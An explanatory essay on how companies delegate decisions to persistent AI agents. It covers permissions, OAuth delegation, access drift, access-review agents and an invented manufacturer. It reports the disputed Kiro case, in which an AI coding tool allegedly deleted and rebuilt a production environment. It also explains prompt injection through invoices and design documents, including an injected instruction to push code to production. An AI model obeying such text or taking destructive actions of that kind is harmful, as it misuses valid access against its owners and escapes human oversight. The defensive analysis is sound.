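# Delegating operational decisions to persistent AI agents inside companies

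## What persistent agents are and what companies let them decide

A persistent agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with memory and tools that keeps working across sessions without a person starting each task. In 2026 several large AI companies began selling such agents, and businesses now use AI agents to check supplier invoices, investigate customer complaints and handle internal IT requests. Employees tell ordinary business software what to do, but a company using a persistent agent lets it make some of those choices until someone withdraws that permission. The company has to decide in advance which decisions the agent may make alone.

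### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. A model by itself only produces text, so developers make it an agent by connecting it to tools, which are other programs that search files, open web pages, send email or change database records. The connecting software runs a loop. The model receives the task and writes a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next request. The loop ends when the task is complete or the agent has to wait for a person.

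A model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the software around it stores notes, preferences and past decisions in a memory and includes them in the model's input later. A trigger is whatever starts the loop, such as a user's message, a time of day, or an event like a new request arriving in a queue.

Companies automated office work long before language models, mostly with scripts. A programmer writes every step and condition of a script in advance, so the same input leads to the same action, and anyone who can read the code can find the line that caused it. In an agent, a language model chooses the steps, working from a goal and limits that someone has written in ordinary language. A script can check whether the total on an invoice matches the total on an order, but it cannot easily check the invoice against a contract whose wording varies by supplier. An agent can do this, but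 it is less predictable than a script because it may respond differently to two requests that mean the same thing but use different words.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from the maker of the Claude models, describes a persistent agent that spends most of its time asleep, so the vendors' term "always-on" is slightly misleading. When an event wakes the agent, it completes one stretch of work (a "run"), saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. The guide lists five components that surround the model: an inbox for events, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox through which work reaches the user. Without the inbox, every source of events would call the agent directly, so two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

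Memory has the largest consequences for a company. *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, OpenAI's white paper on its agent Codex, recommends keeping one long thread for each important stream of work, as a place where "context, preferences, old decisions, and open loops accumulate over time". How an agent handles a request in June may therefore depend on something it stored in March that the person making the request has never seen.

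Anthropic attributes the recent interest in such agents to falling costs and to models that check in with users at more appropriate times. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, switching from its Opus 5 model to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78%, while the saving on typical workloads was 40%. These are Anthropic's figures for its own products, but they help explain why agents that run for months became affordable only in 2026.

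### Permissions and the three grades of delegation

A login is the name and proof of identity that a computer system uses to recognise a user. A permission is a rule that allows a login to do a particular thing, such as read a folder or pay an invoice. Employees have their own logins, and software that runs unattended often has one too, called a service account. An agent may instead have delegated access, which lets it act on behalf of a named person within limits set for the agent. A log is a system's time-stamped record of what each login was used to do. An approval is a decision by a person or another system to let a proposed action go ahead, and an approval gate is a point where the agent must wait for one.

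An agent's login may permit actions that its manager has forbidden. A manager may tell an agent to archive old files and never delete them, for example, while its login allows both. The computer system enforces only the login's permissions, so the ban on deleting depends on the model following its instructions.

Companies can delegate a decision to an agent at three levels. At the lowest, the agent gathers information and recommends an answer, and a person decides and acts. At the second, the agent prepares the whole action but carries it out only after someone approves it. At the highest, the agent has standing authority, which is permission to make a certain kind of decision without asking each time, until the company withdraws it. A person sees every case at the first two levels, but under standing authority people see only the cases that the agent passes on or that someone later looks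 up in the log.

Most products mix the grades. One example is Claude Duet, an agent that Anthropic opened to a limited group in October. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Duet prepares payroll for the user to review, which is a recommendation. It has to ask before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything. Some actions, such as trading securities or moving money between accounts, are off limits even if the user approves. But Duet also watches the user's connected accounts and, without asking, brings up only the items it classes as needing attention. This filtering is a decision under standing authority, though it looks like the most harmless of Duet's powers. It is hard to check because the user does not see what the agent left out, and Anthropic concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency.

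### What vendors offer

Frontier, a platform for building and managing agents, is the product OpenAI aims most directly at large organisations. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 5 February, describing "AI coworkers" that connect to data warehouses, customer records and ticketing tools, build up memories from past work, and each have their own identity and explicit permissions. HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first to adopt it, though OpenAI initially offered it only to a limited set of customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions* reports that one system of identity and access management covers both employees and agents. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents* quotes OpenAI's further promises that customers can limit access "to exactly what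 each task requires" and that agents' actions are "visible and auditable". These are a seller's claims about what customers can set up, and they don't show what customers have set up. In OpenAI's own showcase for Frontier, agents at a hardware manufacturer search logs, documents and code for the likely cause of a failed test and suggest what to do next, which is the lowest grade of delegation. Using agents cut the search from about four hours to a few minutes.

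Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September, are personal agents. Each dot has its own cloud computer, works towards its user's goals around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 applications, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch announcement. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that users write their own rules on what a dot may do and when it must ask, but that changing passwords and permanently deleting data always require explicit consent. For all other actions, whether a dot needs approval or has standing authority is therefore a setting, which an individual employee may choose.

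In about nine weeks, Dots went from off by default to on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots* reported that, at launch, these organisations could try a beta version once an administrator had switched it on. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported that access was extended to all Business Standard users in November. By 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots were "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise". Users must still connect applications before a dot can do much with them. OpenAI also plans to give every dot its own email address, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus* (2026).

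Competitors sell similar agents. Perplexity, an AI search company, released Teammates in November. A customer gives each Teammate a role, a standing brief and rules for when to involve the user, and it works with the permissions the user has installed. The sample jobs listed in Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* include an on-call engineer that investigates alerts and opens repair requests. According to the same article, Claude Duet is open only to some individual subscribers in the United States and checks connected accounts every few hours. Dimache's blog post *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) adds Google's Gemini Spark, Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot, Amazon Quick and Meta's Muse to the list. Dimache finds that vendors differ in how they identify agents, how they handle approval of risky actions and how much of the log a customer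 can see.

Codex's persistent mode attracted more press attention than most of these, although OpenAI had not announced it. Codex began as a tool that writes software. On 27 August, Wired reported that the public code of its command-line version contained an unreleased "Persistent Mode", in which the agent would keep working until a user told it to stop. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, notes that test builds of the next version were starting to circulate at the time. According to published accounts of the code, the mode would lengthen the agent's working time without changing its permissions, and the agent would still need human authorisation to act outside the user's own environment. Gizmodo, in *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, expected the feature to spread from the command line to the desktop version. OpenAI does not appear to have released anything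 under that name by early December. The cloud version of Codex does offer part of the idea, since it keeps working on a remote computer after the user closes the laptop, as IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI amplia Codex* reports.

### What the AI companies do in their own offices

A Wall Street Journal report on work inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, summarised by NDTV, gives a closer view of what agents do in practice than product pages, which describe what an agent could do. But all three companies sell these tools and had reason to offer good examples.

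At OpenAI, an employee handling a customer complaint about a billing mistake used to contact the billing or operations team. Now Codex checks the records and finds the problem, and the employee reviews and confirms the result. Codex also reads what new employees have disclosed about outside ties, drafts replies and flags possible conflicts of interest. The report compares this work to a junior lawyer's. Google uses an agent to compare vendors' invoices with their contracts, which a team used to read themselves. The head of its business services says the company can now review five times as many invoices. At Anthropic, Claude builds event pages for marketing campaigns and uploads data. A single upload used to take an employee between 15 minutes and an hour. One AI role does the work, another checks or summarises it, and an employee reviews everything at the end.

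A person still takes the last step in the OpenAI billing case and at Anthropic, so these are examples of the two lower grades. It is unclear from the account of Google's invoices what happens when the agent finds no discrepancy, or whether anyone looks at the invoice before the company pays it. In the billing case, an account director at OpenAI praised Codex for "removing reliance on other teams". A second department used to examine the complaint, but now the only person who checks the answer is the person who wanted it.

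### How many companies use agents

The most useful adoption figures come from a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI and so has an interest in the subject. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year before. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share was 22%, almost unchanged. The shares for individual functions were much lower. The highest was for IT, where 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents.

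"Scaling" is the stage after experimenting and piloting, and it measures how widely a company uses agents, not how much authority they have. A company in which hundreds of agents draft replies for employees to send would count as scaling, while one that lets a single agent grant access to the payroll system might count as piloting. The survey also defines agents by technical ability, as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which includes agents that a person starts afresh for every task. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of how many large companies have given an agent standing authority, and that number could be far smaller. The 6% of respondents whom Tinkoff and colleagues class as high performers were much more likely than others to be working on the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions by AI, which hints that heavy users see the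 problem.

Other figures also count companies or agents rather than the decisions agents make. The consultancy EY and the Confederation of Indian Industry surveyed more than 200 Indian companies and found 24% already deploying agentic AI, according to Business Today. The research firm Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company could be using more than 150,000 agents within two years, NDTV reports.

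### An invented company

Published cases rarely describe an agent's authority in full, so this example is invented. Aldermoor Instruments is a fictional manufacturer with 2,000 employees. Its IT department runs a persistent agent that handles about 400 access requests a week, which are requests from employees to use a system or folder. The agent also sorts the IT queue, giving each incoming ticket a priority and a team. Five service-desk employees used to do both jobs by hand, and they now deal with the tickets the agent assigns to them. The IT manager set the following limits when the company installed the agent, and they hold until she changes them.

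| Work | Volume | Grade of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to shared folders, standard software and mailing lists | 300 requests a week | Standing authority |
| Access to payroll, finance and customer data | 80 requests a week | Acts after approval by the manager responsible for the system |
| Administrator rights, and requests that the access policy does not cover | 20 requests a week | Recommends; an IT security employee decides and acts |
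| Priority and team for each ticket in the IT queue | Every ticket | Standing authority |

Suppose a designer at Aldermoor moves to the marketing department and asks for the campaign folder. Her ticket triggers the agent, which looks up her new role in the personnel system, reads the access policy, retrieves its notes on earlier requests from marketing, adds her login to the group that can open the folder, writes a line in the ticket and goes idle. Nobody else at Aldermoor has seen the request. If she had asked for customers' payment records, the agent would have prepared the same kind of change but waited at an approval gate for the manager of that system. At 300 requests a week, the agent grants or refuses access on its own about 15,600 times a year.

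## How an agent gets access to company systems and keeps it

An agent can open a folder or change a record only if the system that holds it accepts the login the agent uses. Companies arrange this in three ways: the agent borrows an employee's login, uses one service account for everyone who sends it work, or has its own identity and receives delegated access from a particular person. The arrangement determines whose permissions apply when someone asks the agent for something. It also affects how easily the company can revoke the agent's access, which matters more for an agent that runs for months than for a program that runs for a minute.

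### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it borrow an employee's login. The employee signs in, and the agent works in the same session or uses a token, a block of data that a program presents to a system in place of a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard, calls this impersonation. Within the limits of the token, the agent has the employee's rights, and the systems it uses cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. A company may restrict the token to certain functions, a short period or a single use.

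An agent that uses an employee's login can open only what that employee can open. Wing Security, which sells agent-monitoring software, makes this point in an article for The Hacker News and considers such personal agents the easiest kind to govern. But most employees have many more permissions than any single task needs. A finance manager who asks an agent to summarise three invoices may also be giving it the ability to pay them. That breaks the rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. If the agent paid an invoice, the log would list the manager as the payer.

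With a service account, the agent can work at night and serve a whole department. It proves its identity with a secret such as an API key, a long password that one program sends to another. In another article for The Hacker News, Wing Security says companies often give these accounts secrets that stay valid for a long time and permissions for more systems than any single user would need, because they want the agent to handle whatever people ask. The article has no data on how common this is, and Wing Security sells a remedy for it. Still, companies have a clear incentive to grant broad permissions, because an agent that often lacks access is not much use and the quickest fix is to give its account more.

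### Giving the agent its own identity

In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and also carries proof of whom it is working for. This arrangement usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a program trade the tokens it has for a new one that suits a particular system.

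In the following invented exchange, Maria, who works in finance at Aldermoor, asks a reporting agent for a list of overdue invoices.

1. Maria signs in, and Aldermoor's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, gives her a token in her name. It can include a field called "may_act", which lists the reporting agent as a program allowed to act for her.
2. The agent obtains a token that proves its own identity.
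3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server. Maria's is the "subject token" and the agent's is the "actor token". The request also names the system the agent wants to use and the permissions it wants there.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that its policy allows this agent to act for Maria. It then issues a new token.
5. The agent presents the new token to the finance system, which reads both names and decides whether to return the invoices.

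In simplified form, the new token contains these fields:

```
{
  "iss":   "Aldermoor authorisation server",
  "aud":   "finance system",
  "sub":   "maria",
  "act":   { "sub": "reporting-agent" },
  "scope": "read invoices",
  "exp":   "10:00"
}
```

The "sub" field names Maria, whose authority the agent is using, and "act" names the agent. The remaining fields give the issuer, the system that may accept the token, the permitted operations and the expiry time. Issuers usually sign tokens, so a system can detect whether anyone has altered the names. In Jones and colleagues' examples, tokens last between a minute and an hour.

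A product can use token exchange and still get a token that does not name the agent. If the agent sends only Maria's token and not its own, the new token contains only her name, and the agent is impersonating her. If the agent sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token contains both names. A customer therefore cannot tell from a vendor's statement that its agents "support OAuth" whether the tokens will name the agent.

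Delegation becomes harder to track when the reporting agent passes part of the job to a second agent. The new token can list the second agent as the current actor, with the reporting agent nested inside as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues include earlier actors for information only, and a system must ignore them when it decides on access. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking such a chain over several exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar lack of common rules for how different kinds of token represent an agent acting for a person. Both texts are drafts that propose additions to the standard, so companies cannot yet assume that different vendors' products will handle these chains the same way.

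Few companies seem to treat AI agents as independent identities. *AI agents are acting like employees* (Mountstephen, 2026) cites a survey in which 22% of organisations did. The survey was by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, and Mountstephen is an executive at Okta, which sells identity management. Both companies gain if customers find the figure alarming.

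### Whose permissions apply

The difference between the arrangements is easiest to see with sets. Let U be the set of actions the user may take, A the set the agent's own account allows, and T the set the current task needs. Let E be the agent's effective permissions, the set of actions it can actually take for that user. The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets.

- With a borrowed login, E = U.
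- With a shared service account, E = A, whoever is asking.
- With delegated access, E = U ∩ A ∩ T.

Suppose Tom joins Aldermoor's sales department. He is allowed to read the sales figures and the product catalogue, while the reporting agent's account can read the sales figures, customer contracts and payroll. Tom asks the agent why selling costs in the northern region rose last quarter. Answering him requires both the sales figures and payroll.

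| Arrangement | Effective permissions | What happens to Tom's question |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Sales figures, product catalogue | The payroll system refuses the agent |
| Shared service account | Sales figures, customer contracts, payroll | The agent answers in full and lists the salaries of four colleagues |
| Own identity with delegated access | Sales figures | The payroll system refuses the agent |

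The shared account let Tom get information through the agent that he could not open himself. He did not attack anything, and may not have known that salaries were part of the answer. Delegated access prevents this but makes the agent less helpful, since Tom's question was reasonable. Aldermoor could solve that by creating a separate permission to read regional payroll totals and giving it to both Tom and the agent. Someone has to think of this and set it up, which is unnecessary with a shared account that has wide access.

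The overlap is also not automatic. Ibrahim and Li (2026) note in *Overlaying Governance* that the scope in an OAuth token limits what a program may do on a user's behalf but does not define the user's own permissions. The system that holds the data still has to check the user's permissions. If Aldermoor's authorisation server issued a token with the scope "read payroll" for Tom, and the payroll system checked only the scope, Tom would get the salaries even though the token correctly contained both names.

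When an agent grants access, the formula does not limit it to the requester's own permissions. Suppose a designer asks Aldermoor's IT agent for access to the campaign folder, which she cannot grant herself. If she counted as the user, the overlap would be empty, and the agent could never help anyone. The agent must therefore act for someone who may already change folder permissions, such as the IT manager. U is then the manager's set, which covers nearly every folder in the company and is the same for every employee who sends a request. The limit on the agent's account, the access policy, and the model's reading of that policy must protect the other folders.

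### The confused deputy

Security researchers call Tom's case a confused deputy problem, in which a program mistakenly uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it would store its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, which Tymshare had given it permission to write to. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

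The compiler had no reason to write to the billing file, which the customer was not permitted to change. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Checking file names did not help, because the compiler's programmers could not list every sensitive file in advance. Tymshare then added a function that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit its use, so customers can only hand over files they may already use.

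The reporting agent is in the compiler's position because it carries out Tom's request with Aldermoor's authority. A token that contains both names partly solves this in the way Hardy wanted, since it ties each request to the authority of the person who made it. Wing Security's article on shared accounts gives a similar, unsourced illustration, in which a new employee called John asks a marketing agent about lost customers and receives records he could not open himself. The company's staff chose to give the agent broad access and not to pass on the identity of the person asking. Both were configuration choices, so I think the article is wrong to conclude that "nothing was misconfigured".

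Someone outside the company can misdirect an agent without talking to it. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to separate them. Anyone who can get a document to the agent, such as a supplier sending an invoice, can include text that resembles an instruction. If the model follows it, the agent uses a valid login to do something its owner never asked for, so the system that receives the request has no grounds for rejecting it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

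Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a developer, Alice, who delegates work to a planning agent. The planner passes a design document to a second agent, which is only allowed to read. The document contains a malicious instruction to push the code repository's contents to production, the live system that customers use. The instruction may mislead the reading agent, but its attempt fails because it has no access to the repository. A push could succeed only through another agent that had received repository access separately. This is safer than using one agent that can do everything, but a coding team will usually have given some agent that access. If the reading agent included the instruction in its summary and the planner acted on it, the push could still pass every permission check.

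### Why access outlasts the task

When an employee leaves, the personnel department records a date and the IT department closes the login. Mountstephen observes that companies built their security around hiring, monitoring and departure, a sequence that agents don't go through. When an agent's project ends, the personnel system records no departure, and the agent's account stays open until someone remembers to close it.

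An agent's account tends to gain permissions over time. Wing Security calls this access drift in its article on personal and shared agents. A team connects the agent to another application, employees change roles, the team breaks up, and the agent keeps its existing access throughout. Removing a permission is riskier for the person who does it than leaving it in place, because a process that still depends on it may stop working. According to the same article, shared agents often have no clear owner. Without one, nobody can tell which permissions are still in use.

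Some credentials stay valid for a long time because a persistent agent needs access even when no employee is signed in. An agent with a service account usually uses an API key, which may remain valid until someone replaces it. An agent with delegated access can use a refresh token to obtain new short-lived tokens. Jones and colleagues explain that a server may issue a refresh token when a program needs access after the original credential has stopped being valid, for instance because the user is no longer present. The one-hour limit on each short-lived token offers less protection than it seems to, because the agent can keep renewing its access.

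Withdrawing the original credential may not end the access either. Under the standard, exchanging a token creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Suppose Maria leaves Aldermoor on a Friday and IT cancels her login and its tokens at 17:00. If the reporting agent exchanged her token at 16:50 for one that lasts an hour, it can go on reading invoices in her name until 17:50. When a token is cancelled, some authorisation servers also cancel the tokens they issued in exchange for it, but Jones and colleagues say this depends on the implementation. A company that wants cancellation to take effect immediately has to ask its supplier whether it does, and test it.

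An agent's access can have effects even after every token has expired. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agent permissions, lists several. Cancelling an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted to another service. A second agent may carry on with its part of a job after the first has changed the plan. Data the agent copied stays in its storage, and nobody can recall a delivered message. A persistent agent also keeps data in its memory, so a note based on a confidential contract can still influence its answers after the company has closed its access to contracts.

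### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer reportedly stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* entry. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use the service to track their spending. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon's engineers let Kiro, the company's AI tool for writing and running software, make changes, and that it deleted part of the working environment and rebuilt it. The incident started a public argument about whether access settings or the agent's decision had caused the failure.

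According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises a version in which Kiro itself decided to delete and re-create the environment.

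Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident. According to CRN, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts.

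These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Access settings determine which actions are possible, and the person or agent using the access chooses among them. If the role was too broad, Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the environment by hand, but that does not show that an engineer would have done so. Amazon has not published its internal review, so outsiders cannot establish what Kiro proposed, whether anyone authorised the deletion, or how the role came to be too broad. The sources for the opposing account are anonymous.

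After the deletion, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, among other safeguards. Correcting the role would have been enough to prevent this deletion, but Amazon evidently thought its settings also needed a second person's judgement about who should have access. The case is a limited guide to persistent agents, since nothing in these accounts shows that Kiro was running a task that no person had started.

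### What authorisation research has solved

Researchers have made the most progress on checking whether an agent may take a given action for a given person. Ibrahim and Li add agents to a company's existing access rules. Their system stores people, agents, folders and delegations as points and links in a graph. An agent may view a folder only if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may view that folder, and only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent work inside the company network.

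If the existing rules meet certain conditions, the system provably never allows an agent an action unless a person with that permission stands at the start of the chain. The system checks the graph at each request, so removing a delegation takes effect at the next check, which avoids the problem of Maria's leftover token. In tests on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Average times in the largest tests were about twice those of the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were slow.

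The proof covers only requests that reach the checking system. An agent with an old API key that opens the payroll database directly can bypass the graph. Each company must also define what counts as a narrower task, because there is no general ordering of tasks from broad to narrow. Ibrahim and Li can represent "this folder and everything inside it", but a limit such as "only what the quarterly report needs" has no obvious place in a graph.

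Zhou and Zhang sort the wider research into four families. One turns a company's rules or a task description into restrictions that a program can enforce. Another ties each agent to the person it represents and limits what it may pass on to other agents. A third checks actions as they happen. Progent, for example, examines each tool call and its details, and requires approval before an agent's permissions grow. The fourth follows data after an agent has read it. One such system, CaMeL, separates planning from the processing of untrusted documents and records where each piece of information came from, so that text in an invoice cannot be used as the address for a payment. Every method depends on something outside itself, such as a correct translation of the rules or an accurate description of what a tool does.

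Restrictions can also disappear between components that each work correctly. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to one recipient, Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any text to anyone. Zhou and Zhang require that the set of actions the credentials and checks allow in practice lie within the set the user approved. This arrangement fails that test because the credential, though genuine, also allows a message to Bob. OAuth scopes with broad names make this failure more likely.

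Limits that several agents share cause a different problem. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with the same permission. Both stay within their limits, but the company receives two items. The same can happen when a purchase request times out and the agent tries again without knowing that the first attempt succeeded. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before it acts. Payment systems ordinarily do this, but it works less well for agents. A conventional program repeats an identical request, which the seller can recognise as a duplicate, while an agent may rewrite the request or try another shop.

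Least privilege becomes less clear when the agent chooses the method. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One plan processes approved records on the company's own computers. The other collects a broader set of records and sends them to an outside analysis service. A system that grants only what the second plan needs satisfies least privilege, but it still exposes data that the first plan would have kept inside the company. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should first look for a plan that fits within the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none.

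### Permitted and still wrong

All of these methods check whether an action stays within a boundary, so they don't catch a wrong choice inside it. At Aldermoor, the IT agent has standing authority over shared folders. Suppose marketing has two folders with similar names, one for the current campaign and one for an unannounced product. The designer asks for "the campaign folder" and the agent adds her to the wrong one. Its account permits the change, the IT manager's authority covers it, and the task is to grant access to a marketing folder. The token is valid and contains the right names.

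Aldermoor could tighten the boundary by removing the agent's access to the unannounced product's folder, and it should for a folder that sensitive. It could also define each task so narrowly that the agent could make only the correct change. But then someone would have to work out in advance which folder the employee needs for every ticket, which is the decision the company gave to the agent.

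## Agents that grant access, route work and set priorities

An agent can make several kinds of mistakes with an access request, such as giving an employee access to the wrong marketing folder. It has to work out what the employee wants, find the rule that applies, get any approval the rule requires and make the change. Months later, a person or a program has to decide whether the employee should keep the access. An agent that sorts tickets also makes decisions, but an employee may never learn that it put their ticket last.

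### From request to grant

People usually request access in a sentence or two of ordinary language, so the first step is to classify the request. Kortix, a company that sells AI agents, offers instructions for an agent that handles access requests in a chat channel. The agent identifies who is asking, which system they want and for what task. If someone writes only "I need access to prod", the agent asks one clarifying question and leaves the request for a later run. Otherwise it prepares the grant and waits for someone on a list of approvers to reply "approve".

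The next step is to check the request against company policy. ConductorOne's *Policies*, a manual page for access-management software, gives typical rules. One automatically approves employees' requests for basic collaboration software but sends contractors' requests to a manager. Another requires two approvals for access to cloud infrastructure. A conventional program can apply such rules without a language model.

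But the rules apply to the category of a request, and a model may have chosen that category. Suppose a new member of Aldermoor's marketing team asks for "the spring campaign list". If the agent classes the list as a shared folder, it grants access under its standing authority. If it classes the list as customer data, the manager responsible for that system has to approve. If the agent mistakes customer data for a shared folder, the request never reaches the manager, so the approval gate cannot catch the mistake.

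Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An employee who can add suppliers to the finance system and also approve payments could invent a supplier and pay it. Companies prevent this with separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests or prepares an action may not also approve it. An agent that looks at one request at a time could find each permission reasonable for someone in purchasing. Catching the conflict requires a list of forbidden combinations and a record of the permissions the employee already has.

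Entra, Microsoft's identity and access management product, can run separation-of-duties checks on access requests and require several approvals. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits to Microsoft's manuals, gives the example of an employee who wants confidential customer data from a marketing application in Europe. The request could need approval from the employee's manager, from a department lead or the resource owner, and from a security risk officer.

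Hours or days may pass between approving a change and making it. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, separate the part of a system that requests an action from the part that authorises and carries it out. They want the system to check authorisation again when it carries out a deferred action, because circumstances may have changed. If the Aldermoor employee leaves marketing on Wednesday, an approval from Monday should not give her the customer list on Thursday.

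### Reviewing access that employees already have

A company can set an expiry date on each grant, so that the system removes the access unless the employee renews it. It can also hold periodic reviews in which managers or folder owners confirm or reject each person's access. According to Microsoft's training material, administrators schedule these reviews in Entra, and the software removes any access that a reviewer rejects.

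Microsoft built an agent to help the reviewers. Bawa (2025), in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, announced a public preview of the Access Review Agent on 30 September 2025. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent ran once a day and looked for open reviews that an administrator had flagged for it. For each person's access it considered up to seven signals:

- whether the person had signed in recently
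- whether the person had much in common with others who had the same access
- whether the account was still enabled
- whether the person's employment had ended
- whether the person had changed jobs within the company in the past 30 days
- what reviewers had decided in earlier rounds
- how the original request and approval had gone, for some kinds of access

A fixed scoring method, as predictable as a script, turned the signals into a recommendation to approve or deny. A language model then wrote a short justification from the same signals and answered the reviewer's questions in Microsoft Teams. The reviewer made the final decision, and Entra recorded it under the reviewer's identity. The language model did not make the recommendation, although Microsoft's launch post had promised "intelligent, AI-powered decisions".

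These signals are good at finding access that someone no longer needs, but much worse at finding access that they should never have received. For example, the designer whom Aldermoor's agent added to the folder for an unannounced product still works at the company, has an enabled account and signs in every day. Other people in marketing have the same access, so she looks like a typical member of the group. Her recent move might count against her, but only for 30 days. If a reviewer approves the access once, that approval becomes a signal in the next review.

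Microsoft noted that the agent's justifications might also show reviewers information they could not see outside the review. This resembles the confused deputy problem, except that Microsoft disclosed it and intended reviewers to have the information for the review.

Microsoft withdrew the preview on 27 March 2026 and never made the agent generally available. It said it was reassessing the product after customer feedback and would use what it had learned in its ordinary review tools. It did not publish the feedback, so the withdrawal does not show whether the agent's recommendations were poor. Even if they were good, the published limit of 35 decisions per review would have been a problem for a large company. Aldermoor's agent and the managers who act on its advice could easily make more than 4,000 grants in 90 days, which would require over a hundred reviews.

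### How wrong grants accumulate

Even a small error rate produces many wrong grants if nobody removes them. Suppose the agent approves 90% of Aldermoor's 400 weekly requests and 1% of its approvals are wrong (these rates are invented). For simplicity, the approvals include sensitive requests for which the agent only prepares or recommends the grant, assuming the responsible employees accept its advice.

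```
Approvals per week        = 400 × 0.90   = 360
Wrong grants per week     = 360 × 0.01   = 3.6
After a year, no expiry   = 3.6 × 52     = about 187
At any time, 90-day expiry = 3.6 × 90/7  = about 46
```

Without expiry, the number of wrong grants in force keeps growing and reaches about 374 after two years. With a 90-day expiry, it rises for the first three months and then stays at about 46, because old wrong grants expire as fast as the agent makes new ones. For the 300 weekly requests that the agent decides alone, the number reaches about 140 after a year without expiry and levels off at about 35 with it.

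The figure of 46 is correct only if nobody renews a wrong grant. If employees renew half of the wrong grants each time they expire, the average one lasts twice as long and the total eventually settles at about 93. Expiry works best when the employee never wanted the access. The designer wanted a different folder, so she has no reason to renew her access to the unannounced product. An employee who wanted confidential files and got them by mistake will probably ask to keep them, and an agent that misread the policy the first time may misread it again.

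Expiry also creates work. From about three months after Aldermoor introduces it, 360 grants expire every week, of which 356 were correct. If the employees still need their access, the number of requests nearly doubles. Aldermoor could reduce this work by setting short expiry periods for sensitive systems and long ones for basic software. More mistaken grants would then remain in place for basic software, where they do less damage.

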